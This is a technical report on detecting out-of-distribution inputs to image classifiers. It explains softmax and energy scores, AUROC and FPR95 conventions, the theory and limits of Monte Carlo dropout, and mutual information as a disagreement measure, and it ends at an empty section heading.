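# Monte Carlo dropout disagreement and energy scores as signals of out-of-distribution inputs

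## The detection task and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the problem of recognising when an input to a trained model is not the kind of data the model was trained on. It arises with any classifier that has a fixed list of classes, because the classifier assigns one of them to every input. CIFAR-10, a research dataset, holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A classifier trained on it will label even a photograph of a house number as an animal or a vehicle. It can also be confident in that label. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) shows an example in which a CIFAR-10 classifier gave one class a probability of 0.99 for a picture from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, compared with 1.0 for a picture from CIFAR-10.

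A detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it seems and compares that score with a threshold. The system can send inputs beyond the threshold to a person or decline to classify them.

### Inputs inside and outside the distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same process as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work, so they proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite for detectors. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD if, for any fraction below 1, some region of image-label pairs contains more than that fraction of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. This is strict, because a distribution that partly overlaps the training distribution does not qualify. A distribution of car images labelled "car" qualifies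 against a dataset of animals, because those image-label pairs have zero density in that dataset.

This definition depends on the input's label. A blurred photograph of a dog may look like nothing in the training set, but "dog" is still the right answer and the classifier should give it. Researchers call it covariate shift when familiar classes look different, and semantic shift when new classes appear. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as separate axes and gives examples from deployed systems. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that never learned the category, while night-time driving changes how familiar categories look. Image benchmarks mostly use OOD only for new classes and count covariate-shifted inputs as ID because, as *COOkeD* (2025) puts it, the classifier should be able to handle them. Usage varies, and a paper that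 tests "distribution shift" may mean either kind.

New classes can also be nearer to the training classes or further from them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects in CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, such as bottles and apples, as near OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far OOD. The house number in the opening example is therefore a far case, and supposedly an easy one. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the earlier version of the suite, defined near OOD as semantic shift alone and far OOD as semantic shift with an obvious covariate shift. Good results on far OOD are therefore somewhat hard to interpret, because a detector may be responding to the change of style and hardly at all to the new class. For ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by how well detectors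 performed on them instead of by meaning, so "near" there partly means "difficult" by definition.

Several neighbouring fields work on nearly the same problem under other names. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them: open-set recognition withholds some classes of a dataset from training and tests whether the model detects them, novelty detection has only one known class, and anomaly detection allows for some anomalies in the training data.

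### Logits, softmax and the largest probability

For each class, a classifier computes a raw number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and truck, with logits 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 63.0, and the probabilities come out at 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 after rounding. Entropy condenses such a list into one measure of spread:

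$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

The example has an entropy of 0.44, using natural logarithms. With three classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has probability 1, to 1.10, when all three probabilities are equal.

The simplest detector uses only the largest probability, here 0.87, and flags the input when that value is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score, the maximum softmax probability, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and later papers still compare their results against it.

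Its weakness is that it can stay near 1 on inputs that are unrelated to any class. The probabilities must sum to 1 over the known classes, so none is left for "something else". The exponential then exaggerates the gaps between the logits. Doubling the three logits above raises the largest probability from 0.87 to 0.98. In a ten-class classifier, a lead of 7 over each of the nine other logits gives 0.99, whether the leading logit is 12 or 2.

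Ordinary training also doesn't discourage such leads on foreign inputs, because the training data contain no foreign inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs. An airplane resembles neither, but if it shares a feature that separates the two, the classifier may label it with confidence. Classifiers can also be confident about pure noise. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted class was 91%.

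### Ambiguous data and missing knowledge

A low maximum probability can arise for two unrelated reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a smudged digit may be a 4 or a 9, and more training data would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data do not determine which model parameters are right, and more data would in principle reduce it. A single softmax output does not separate the two. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 may mean that the input is ambiguous in a way the training data covered well, or that the classifier had no training data like it.

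Epistemic uncertainty looks like the natural OOD signal. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) call an instance from a distribution the model has never seen "the prototypical case of ignorance". A smudged digit should have high aleatoric uncertainty but little epistemic uncertainty, because the training set contains plenty of digits like it. A house number given to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles should have high epistemic uncertainty. This expectation is common enough that researchers now use OOD detection to grade measures of epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) did so with ensembles, dropout networks and a Laplace approximation (a Gaussian fitted around the trained weights). Of the three measures it compared on CIFAR-10, mutual information performed best. Mutual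 information is high when several predictions for the same input are individually confident but disagree.

In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variability may count as either depending on the model class and the features chosen. Li and colleagues object to inferring from a classifier's uncertainty that an input is out-of-distribution. They argue that uncertainty about which known label fits an input is a different quantity from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. They extend the objection to Bayesian methods and ensembles, which are designed to represent epistemic uncertainty.

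Missing data produces disagreement only if the models that fit the training data treat the new input differently. In the cat-and-dog example, if the models have all learned the same feature, and the airplane has it, they will agree and all be wrong. How often that happens has to be measured, because it does not follow from the definition of epistemic uncertainty.

### AUROC and FPR95

Evaluating a detector requires a set of ID test inputs, a set of OOD test inputs, and a way to compare their scores. Papers differ on whether a higher score indicates ID or OOD. In this report, a higher score means an input is more likely OOD, so the maximum softmax probability gets a minus sign.

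The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. Suppose three ID inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.5 and 0.9. The OOD input has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scoring would give 50% on average.

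Because only the order of the scores matters, a score can be misleading as a probability and still rank inputs well. The digit classifier that was 91% confident about noise was usually even more confident about real digits, so its maximum softmax probability separated the two with an AUROC of 90%. AUROC falls further when the out-of-distribution inputs resemble the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, and the AUROC was 80% for words from tweets but only 61% for words from weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire.

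A detector's score also depends on the choice of ID test set. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues measured a near-OOD AUROC of 76.0% for the maximum softmax probability. It fell to 60.8% when they added corrupted, restyled and resampled images of the known classes to the ID side, because much of what the detector flagged was known classes with an unfamiliar appearance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) notes that AUROC depends on both the quality of the uncertainty measure and the type of shift in the test, so a ranking of detectors on one pair of datasets may not hold on another.

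A deployed detector needs a threshold, and FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Unlike AUROC, FPR95 depends on which class is called positive. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs and flags every input above the threshold. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold is set so that 950 OOD inputs are flagged, and FPR95 is the fraction of ID inputs that are also flagged. If ID is the positive class, the threshold is set so that 950 ID inputs are not flagged, and FPR95 is the fraction of OOD inputs that the detector misses.

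| Positive class | Threshold set so that | Errors counted | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | it flags 950 OOD inputs | 300 ID inputs flagged | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| ID | it accepts 950 ID inputs | 400 OOD inputs accepted | 400/1,000 = 40% |

Both rows describe the same detector and the same scores. With OOD as the positive class, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. With ID as the positive class, it is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

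Papers differ on whether ID or OOD is the positive class, often without stating the choice. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found studies that cite one another while switching between the two definitions without comment. Liu and colleagues take ID as positive, as did the first version of OpenOOD, but OpenOOD 1.5 takes OOD. More recently, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) takes ID as positive. FPR95 figures are therefore comparable only when they use the same positive class.

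The two measures can also rank scores differently. Liu and colleagues compared the maximum softmax probability with the energy score, computed from the size of the logits, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN as the OOD set. Energy had the better FPR95 (35.6% against 48.5%, lower being better) but the worse AUROC (91.0% against 91.9%). This can happen because FPR95 concerns a single threshold, while AUROC averages over all of them. A claim that one score beats another by a point or so is therefore worth little without the name of the measure.

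### Dropout, and what it might add

Dropout was first used to reduce overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. At each training step, dropout switches off each of the network's units with a fixed probability called the dropout rate (Becktor and colleagues use 10%). The remaining units have to produce the answer, and since a different random set is switched off at each step, the network cannot come to depend on any one unit or fixed combination of units. After training, standard practice is to leave every unit on, so that the same input always gives the same output.

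Monte Carlo dropout keeps randomly switching off units at prediction time and runs the network several times on each input, so the predictions may differ. If this disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, and if epistemic uncertainty is high on OOD inputs, a classifier that already uses dropout can also serve as an OOD detector with some extra computation. Both conditions are open to doubt, and the main question is how reliably disagreement identifies OOD inputs in practice.

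The energy score is a different kind of evidence and needs only one pass. Liu and colleagues report clearly different energies for the two pictures, −11.19 for the CIFAR-10 picture and −7.11 for the house number, although their softmax confidences were almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.99. One hand-picked pair is weak evidence about detection in general, but it raises the questions of what the size of the logits can add to disagreement between passes and whether the two signals fail on the same inputs.

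## How Monte Carlo dropout produces disagreement

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) as a way to get an uncertainty estimate from networks that already use dropout, without changing or retraining them. For a classifier and a single input, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random mask that switches off each unit in the dropout layers with probability $q$, the drop rate. Divide the outputs of the remaining units by $1-q$, so that each unit's average output is the same as without dropout.
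2. Run the network with this mask and keep the vector of class probabilities. This is one pass.
3. Repeat with a new mask each time, until there are $T$ probability vectors.
4. Average the vectors to get the prediction, and measure how much they differ to get the uncertainty.

For regression, the usual measure of disagreement is the variance of the $T$ outputs. For classifiers, it is often mutual information.

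Monte Carlo dropout requires $T$ passes per input instead of one. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. The passes don't depend on each other, so with enough parallel hardware they need not take longer than a single pass, though they still require more computation. If dropout acts only before the last layer, the earlier layers produce the same output in every pass, so only the last layer has to run $T$ times. Other designs use dropout throughout the network. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), for example, describes a model of car-bumper crashes with 25 dropout layers and 50 passes per test case.

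Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the method with a classifier of handwritten digits. They rotated an image of a 1 in steps to make twelve images, and ran 100 passes on each with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer. The classifier labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the middle images, a single pass could give the digit 5 a probability close to 1, but across the 100 passes that probability ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

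A user can also insert dropout masks into a network that was trained without dropout. Its weights weren't trained to give correct outputs with units missing, so the passes may disagree even on ordinary inputs. The theoretical justification for MC dropout doesn't cover such a network either, because it depends on the loss that dropout training minimises.

### Dropout before the last layer

The source of the disagreement is easiest to see when dropout acts only before the last layer, which Gal and Ghahramani call the usual arrangement in convolutional networks, the standard type for images. The earlier layers turn the input into features $h_1, \dots, h_J$, which are the same in every pass. Let $w_{kj}$ be the weight from feature $j$ to class $k$ and $b_k$ a constant for that class. Let $z_j$ be 1 if the mask keeps feature $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. In one pass, the gap between the logits of classes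 $k$ and $l$ is

$$f_k - f_l = b_k - b_l + \sum_j (w_{kj} - w_{lj})\, h_j\, \frac{z_j}{1-q}$$

Only $z_j$ varies between passes. Its variance is $q(1-q)$, so $z_j/(1-q)$ has variance $q/(1-q)$. The mask treats the features independently, which means that their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f_k - f_l) = \frac{q}{1-q} \sum_j (w_{kj} - w_{lj})^2\, h_j^2$$

The softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so this variance causes the differences between passes. The factor in front is 0.11 for a drop rate of 0.1 and 1 for a drop rate of 0.5.

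A large variance is not enough for the passes to disagree about the class. Suppose there are two classes, two features and a drop rate of 0.5, and leave out the constants. For one input, the features contribute 3 and 2 to the gap in favour of the first class. For another they contribute 3 and −2. The variance is 9 + 4 = 13 in both cases, but the average gap is 5 for the first input and 1 for the second. There are only four masks, all equally likely:

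| Features kept | Gap, contributions 3 and 2 | Probability of first class | Gap, contributions 3 and −2 | Probability of first class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.88 |
| First only | 6 | 1.00 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Second only | 4 | 0.98 | −4 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

On the first input, no mask results in a prediction of the second class. On the second input, one mask gives near certainty for the first class and another gives near certainty for the second. Strong disagreement therefore requires features that support different classes, so that the prediction depends on which features the mask keeps.

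In the formula, the variance depends only on the weights, the features and the drop rate. If these are fixed, the variance is the same whether the training set held ten thousand images similar to the input or none.

Training data affect the variance indirectly, through the weights. With a squared-error loss, the average loss over masks at a training example equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction across masks. Dropout training therefore pushes the variance down on the training inputs. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, derives this variance term for linear regression. The classification loss doesn't split into the same two terms, but it is convex in the logits, so variation between passes still raises the average loss above the loss at the average logits.

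So there is reason to expect the passes to agree on familiar inputs, but no similar reason to expect them to disagree on foreign ones, because the training loss doesn't include foreign inputs. If a foreign image activates features that were mostly inactive in training but still have sizeable weights, the variance may well be high. If it activates the same features as an ordinary bird photograph, the passes will agree about as much as they do on the bird.

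### The argument that the passes sample a posterior

Gal and Ghahramani give a Bayesian argument for interpreting the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights $\omega$ before any data are observed. Conditioning on the training data $X, Y$ gives a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data and were plausible under the prior. If weights that are plausible under the posterior give different predictions for an input, the data do not determine the answer for that input.

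Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of realistic size. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $r(\omega)$, which an optimiser picks from a fixed family to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

For dropout, the family consists of random weight matrices of the form

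$$W_i = M_i\, \mathrm{diag}(z_i)$$

where $M_i$ is the ordinary trained matrix of layer $i$ and $z_i$ is a random vector of zeros and ones. Each column of $W_i$ holds the weights leaving one unit, and is either the trained column or entirely zero. Choosing a member of the family means choosing the matrices $M_i$. The member closest to the posterior minimises

$$-\int r(\omega) \log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\, d\omega + \mathrm{KL}\big(r(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

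The first term measures how badly the sampled networks fit the data, and the second how far $r$ has moved from the prior $p(\omega)$.

Gal and Ghahramani approximate the integral using a single random mask per training example, as dropout training already does. They approximate the KL term with a sum of squared weights, which is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The result has the same form as the usual loss for a network with dropout and weight decay. By this argument, anyone who has trained such a network has already fitted $r$, each pass is a sample from it, and averaging $T$ passes approximates the Bayesian prediction.

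This posterior belongs to a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process places probabilities directly on functions, and the deep version stacks several Gaussian processes. An appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* states the result for networks of any depth and any non-linearity, provided that dropout comes before every weight layer. The digit classifier had dropout only before its last weight layer, so the earlier layers had a single fixed set of weights. Disagreement between its passes can therefore reflect at most uncertainty about how to combine the features, not about whether the features are the right ones.

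Another technical problem is that the KL term is infinite, because the dropout family puts all its probability on isolated values (the trained column or zero), whereas the prior is a smooth Gaussian. *Deep Insights* describes the workaround of replacing each isolated value with a narrow Gaussian, but the resulting bound gets looser as the Gaussians narrow and diverges in the limit. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) therefore note in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the dropout objective is not strictly a variational bound.

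Even a flawless derivation would show only that $r$ is the best member of its family, and $r$ could still be a poor match. The first evidence came from Gal and Ghahramani, who compared dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets. Dropout gave the held-out data the highest average log-likelihood on all ten. But the held-out data came from random splits of the same datasets, so the result is little evidence of how dropout behaves on inputs unlike the training data.

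In a second experiment, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on part of a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, about 200 points, and extended the predictions past the end of the training period. With dropout switched off, the network predicted an absurd value and gave no indication of uncertainty. With MC dropout, the prediction was still wrong, but its standard deviation was large. The standard deviation grew with distance from the data for ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, but stayed bounded for tanh units, whose outputs level off. The last-layer formula suggests that this happens because the variance depends on the squared features, which can keep growing with ReLU but not with tanh. In a classifier, this growth may not increase disagreement, because doubling every feature also doubles the average gap (ignoring the constants),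 so each mask still favours the same class.

### More data and the size of the spread

An exact posterior narrows as data accumulate. Osband objected in a 2016 paper that the dropout distribution need not. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later corrected an error in the derivation and kept the conclusion. Osband and colleagues consider about the simplest network possible, which estimates the mean of a random quantity by adding up $d$ equal weights. If the average prediction is $\mu$, its standard deviation across masks is

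$$\sigma = |\mu| \sqrt{\frac{q}{(1-q)\,d}}$$

This is the last-layer formula with $d$ equal contributions, and it doesn't depend on the number of observations. With 20 units and a drop rate of 0.5, the standard deviation is 22% of the mean after either 10 or 10 million observations, whereas the actual uncertainty about the mean would shrink by a factor of about 1,000 between the two. Any two datasets with the same average also give the same spread, even if one is much noisier.

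Osband and colleagues proved that, for networks in general, duplicating every training example leaves the dropout distribution unchanged if the drop rate and the regulariser stay fixed. They concede that this case is "somewhat contrived". Foong and colleagues add that, with a fixed prior, the variational argument requires weight decay to weaken as the dataset grows, rather than stay fixed. Weakening it would not solve the problem in the simple example, because weight decay changes $\mu$ there but not the ratio of $\sigma$ to $\mu$. Osband and colleagues also trained a small network with two hidden layers of 20 units on growing amounts of data, and its dropout spread did not shrink towards zero either.

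This matters more in reinforcement learning, which Osband and colleagues study, than in OOD detection. An agent that samples its decisions from the dropout distribution will keep choosing a worse option at some fixed rate forever. An OOD detector only has to rank inputs, so it can still work with some leftover spread on familiar inputs as long as foreign inputs have more. But that spread makes foreign inputs harder to pick out, and by this analysis more training data may not remove it.

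The main reply is to learn the drop rate from the data. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept that the rate should fall towards zero as data accumulate. They point out that a network with a fixed rate can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, which it needs to fit the data. They therefore optimise each layer's rate along with the weights. The KL term then includes the entropy of the mask, which is largest at a rate of 0.5 and pulls the rate towards that value, more strongly in larger layers. The data-fit term pulls the rate towards zero, and its relative influence grows with the number of examples.

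The dropout rate is hard to optimise directly by gradient descent, because a unit is either on or off and a small change in the rate has no smooth effect on a given mask. Gal and colleagues replace the on-off switch with a number between 0 and 1 that is nearly always close to one end and varies smoothly with the rate. They tested the method on noisy points from a straight line, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. With 10 points, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000 points, the rates were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the predictions were less spread out. The rates fell as expected, but they were still far from zero even though 10,000 points determine a straight line very precisely.

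*Deep Insights* gives the corresponding limit for linear regression. With unlimited data, the best dropout rate is zero, and the distribution collapses to a single set of weights, as a posterior should. Osband and colleagues reply that learned rates improve the approximation in the limit but don't guarantee how fast it improves or how large the error is with finite data.

Choosing the drop rate by the variational objective can also lead to a bad rate. *Deep Insights* compared rates for a network with four hidden layers under several assumptions about the noise in the data. Under two of them, rates with a better objective also gave better predictions on test data. Under a third, the objective was better at a rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, but the predictions were worse. One possible explanation in the chapter is that the drop rate may be part of the model rather than a setting of the approximation.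 Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, argue that MC dropout changes the Bayesian model. If so, the passes may reflect uncertainty under a different model from the one the user had in mind.

Papers also disagree about how much the dropout rate matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, which uses learned rates, gives dependence on a hand-set rate as the main criticism of MC dropout, because too low a rate makes the variance collapse and too high a rate damages the model. But Gal and Ghahramani found almost no difference in spread between rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in their tanh networks once training had converged. With the weights held fixed, the last-layer formula would predict a standard deviation 1.5 times as large at 0.2 as at 0.1, so the weights must have compensated for the higher rate.

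A more basic limitation of learned rates for OOD detection is that each rate applies to a whole layer and to every input. In the last-layer formula, changing $q$ while keeping the weights fixed multiplies the variance for every input by the same factor, so familiar and foreign inputs keep the same order. Learning the rate can make the spread shrink as the total amount of data grows, but it adds no information about where those data lay.

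### Gaps in the data and regions beyond them

Foong and colleagues proved that dropout can't represent high uncertainty in a gap between two groups of training points when the network has one hidden ReLU layer and no dropout on the inputs. The variance of the output is a weighted sum of squared ReLU activations, which are convex functions of the input, so the variance is convex too. On a straight line between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its two end values. If the variance is small at both groups of data, it must therefore be small everywhere between them, whatever the optimiser, the prior or the drop rate.

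The same proof applies to the gap between two logits, because the gap has the same form. In a deeper classifier with dropout only before the last layer, the variance is still convex in the features, but no longer in the pixels. If an OOD image's features are a weighted average of those of two training images, its gap variance can't be larger than both of theirs. The passes may still disagree about its class, because a blend of a cat and a truck may have a mean gap near zero across passes. But a familiar, ambiguous image produces disagreement in the same way, so this disagreement isn't specific to OOD inputs.

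The proof does not apply to networks with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues show that such networks can in principle match any continuous pattern of means and variances, but in practice training did not find these solutions. They compared trained networks with a Gaussian process that represents exact Bayesian inference for infinitely wide networks. The dropout networks' standard deviation was often about ten times too small between two clusters of training data and somewhat too large at the clusters. Adding layers did not reduce these errors.

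In the same study, Foong and colleagues selected training examples from a dataset about ship propulsion, always adding the candidate for which the model's predictive variance was highest. After 50 selections, the dropout network with one hidden layer had a test error of 0.69, compared with 0.22 when the examples were selected at random. The Gaussian process had an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random selection. Deeper dropout networks did about as well as with random selection or slightly better. With the dropout networks, this method kept selecting examples from clusters it had already sampled heavily because the variance there did not fall, which is the problem Osband had raised.

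In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) compared Monte Carlo dropout more directly with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, whose weights they sampled from the posterior with a slow but accurate method. They trained on 15, 50 or 150 points from a known wavy curve with one input, with low or high noise and a gap in the middle of the input range. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a drop rate of 0.15.

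All three models fitted the curve better as the number of points grew. The two Bayesian benchmarks had narrow intervals near the data and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends. The dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere, and in places they were narrower away from the data than near it. More noise made them wider, but by a similar amount across the range. This pattern held across four random starts, although the fitted curve changed.

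A version with two inputs gave the same result. The training points surrounded a circular hole, and the true function oscillated inside it. The Gaussian process had high variance in the hole. The dropout network had the same variance inside the hole as outside, even though its errors inside were large.

These results count against treating dropout spread as a measure of distance from the data, but the comparison has some weaknesses. Djupskås and colleagues used one fixed drop rate at every dataset size, so the experiment doesn't test learned rates. Their Bayesian network used tanh units and their dropout network used ReLU units, so the networks differed in more than their method of inference. *Deep Insights* also explains that the Gaussian process's kernel (the function that sets how strongly nearby outputs are related) builds in the assumption that uncertainty grows away from the data, so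 some of the widening in its uncertainty came from that assumption. Djupskås and colleagues say that fully rejecting Monte Carlo dropout would take further experiments.

The findings may also seem to conflict with the carbon dioxide example, where dropout spread grew outside the data. The networks in that example were much larger, with 1,024 units per layer, and *Deep Insights* reports that larger models tend to give more uncertainty far from the data. Distance probably matters too. If the spread grows only because ReLU features grow, it will change little just past the last training point and a lot far away. ReLU features don't grow this way in a gap in the middle of the data, and the theory and both sets of experiments agree best there.

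### One trained solution or several

Gal and Ghahramani describe the dropout distribution as highly multi-modal, meaning that it has many separate peaks. This is true of the weights, since each column can take two values and the columns can combine in a huge number of ways. But every combination comes from the same trained matrices. Many quite different sets of weights have a low loss, and one training run ends at one of them. The dropout masks only produce variations on that set.

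A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starts, so each may reach a different solution with different features. Training pushes the networks to agree on familiar inputs, but nothing requires them to agree on other inputs. In a survey of uncertainty methods, Gillis and Trappenberg classify MC dropout as sampling from one approximate posterior and attribute the strongest uncertainty estimates to methods that combine several full networks, each with its own parameters.

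The classifier in the earlier example separates cats from dogs by a feature that an airplane happens to share. If dropout is applied only before the last layer, every pass starts with the same features for the airplane. A pass repeats the mistake unless its dropout mask removes the misleading feature, and even removing it won't change the answer if other features support the same one. A second network trained from a different random start may have learned to separate cats from dogs by something the airplane lacks, in which case the two networks can disagree.

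Djupskås and colleagues found some evidence for this difference. When they pooled the predictions of dropout networks from several random starts, the intervals widened in the gap and beyond the data, much as they did for the Bayesian benchmarks. The networks differed most where data were scarce. Because the pooled model is an ensemble of dropout networks, its success can't be attributed to MC dropout alone. The pooled intervals came even closer to the benchmarks when the networks were trained without dropout, which suggests that most of the useful variation came from the random starts rather than the masks. Pooling also requires training several networks, and MC dropout was attractive in practice mainly because it avoided this.

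## What mutual information measures

Mutual information (MI) measures the disagreement between passes with a single number for each input. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual passes.

### Two formulas for the same quantity

Let $p_t$ be the class probabilities from pass $t$, and let $\bar p$ be their average over $T$ passes. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average, $H(\bar p)$. Expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the single passes. MI is the difference between them:

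$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Mutual information (MI) is in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Predictive entropy is usually interpreted as the total uncertainty, expected entropy as the aleatoric part and MI as the epistemic part.

MI can also be written with the KL divergence, which for two lists of class probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

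$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero when the lists are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. Since $\bar p_k$ is the average of the $p_{tk}$, the predictive entropy equals

$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_k p_{tk} \log \bar p_k$$

Subtracting the expected entropy puts $\log p_{tk} - \log \bar p_k$ inside the sum, which gives

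$$\mathrm{MI} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \bar p)$$

Mutual information is the average divergence of each pass's predicted probabilities from the mean across passes. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every pass gives the same probabilities.

MI also can't exceed predictive entropy, because expected entropy is never negative. Suppose the averaged prediction of a ten-class classifier gives one class a probability of 0.99. Its predictive entropy is then at most 0.078 nats, and so is its MI, however much the passes differ. Within that narrow range, an input with a confident average can still have a higher MI than most familiar inputs.

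### Two-class examples

The table shows four pairs of passes through a two-class classifier, with entropies and MI in nats.

| Logits in the two passes | Averaged probabilities | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (6, 0) and (0, 6) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.017 | 0.676 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.582 | 0.111 |
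| (6, 0) and (6, 0) | 0.998, 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0 |

Predictive entropy is at its maximum in all of the top three rows, so it doesn't distinguish them. MI does, because it is high only when the passes give high probability to different classes. It is zero when both passes give the classes equal probability, and close to its maximum when each pass gives nearly all the probability to a different class. With logits of 1 and 0, the passes still favor different classes, but neither does so strongly, and MI is only 0.111.

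In the bottom row, both passes are confident and agree, so both scores are low. They are also low for an out-of-distribution input that the network confidently classifies the same way in every pass. For example, the airplane that shares a feature with cats would have an MI about as low as that of the most ordinary cat photographs.

Passes can also differ in confidence without favouring different classes. In the earlier example with four dropout masks, the input whose features both supported the first class has an MI of 0.19, because one mask leaves the prediction undecided while the other three make it nearly certain. The input whose features supported different classes has an MI of 0.38.

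### From active learning to foreign inputs

MI entered machine learning as a way to choose training examples. In active learning, labels are expensive, so the learner selects which inputs to have labeled. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) start from the goal of choosing the input whose label would most reduce the entropy of the posterior over the model's parameters.

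That reduction is hard to compute directly, because it requires the entropy of a distribution over many parameters (infinitely many in the models of Houlsby and colleagues) and an updated posterior for every candidate input and every label it might receive. But the expected reduction is the mutual information between the parameters and the unknown label, and mutual information is symmetric. The learner can therefore compute how much knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. This is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, and it needs only the current posterior. Houlsby and colleagues called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement because it selects inputs about which plausible parameter settings disagree most.

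A learner that selects inputs by predictive entropy alone may keep requesting labels near the boundary between classes or in noisy regions, where another label adds little information. Houlsby and colleagues avoid this by subtracting expected entropy, which is also high for such inputs, so these inputs have low MI.

Houlsby and colleagues used mutual information (MI) to find which label would give a Gaussian process classifier the most information about its task. OOD detection uses the same formula to judge whether an input belongs to the task at all. In MC dropout, the random mask takes the place of the parameters, so MI measures how much a label drawn from the network's own predictions would reveal about which mask produced it. MI therefore reflects missing knowledge only to the extent that variation between masks does.

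### Estimation from a limited number of passes

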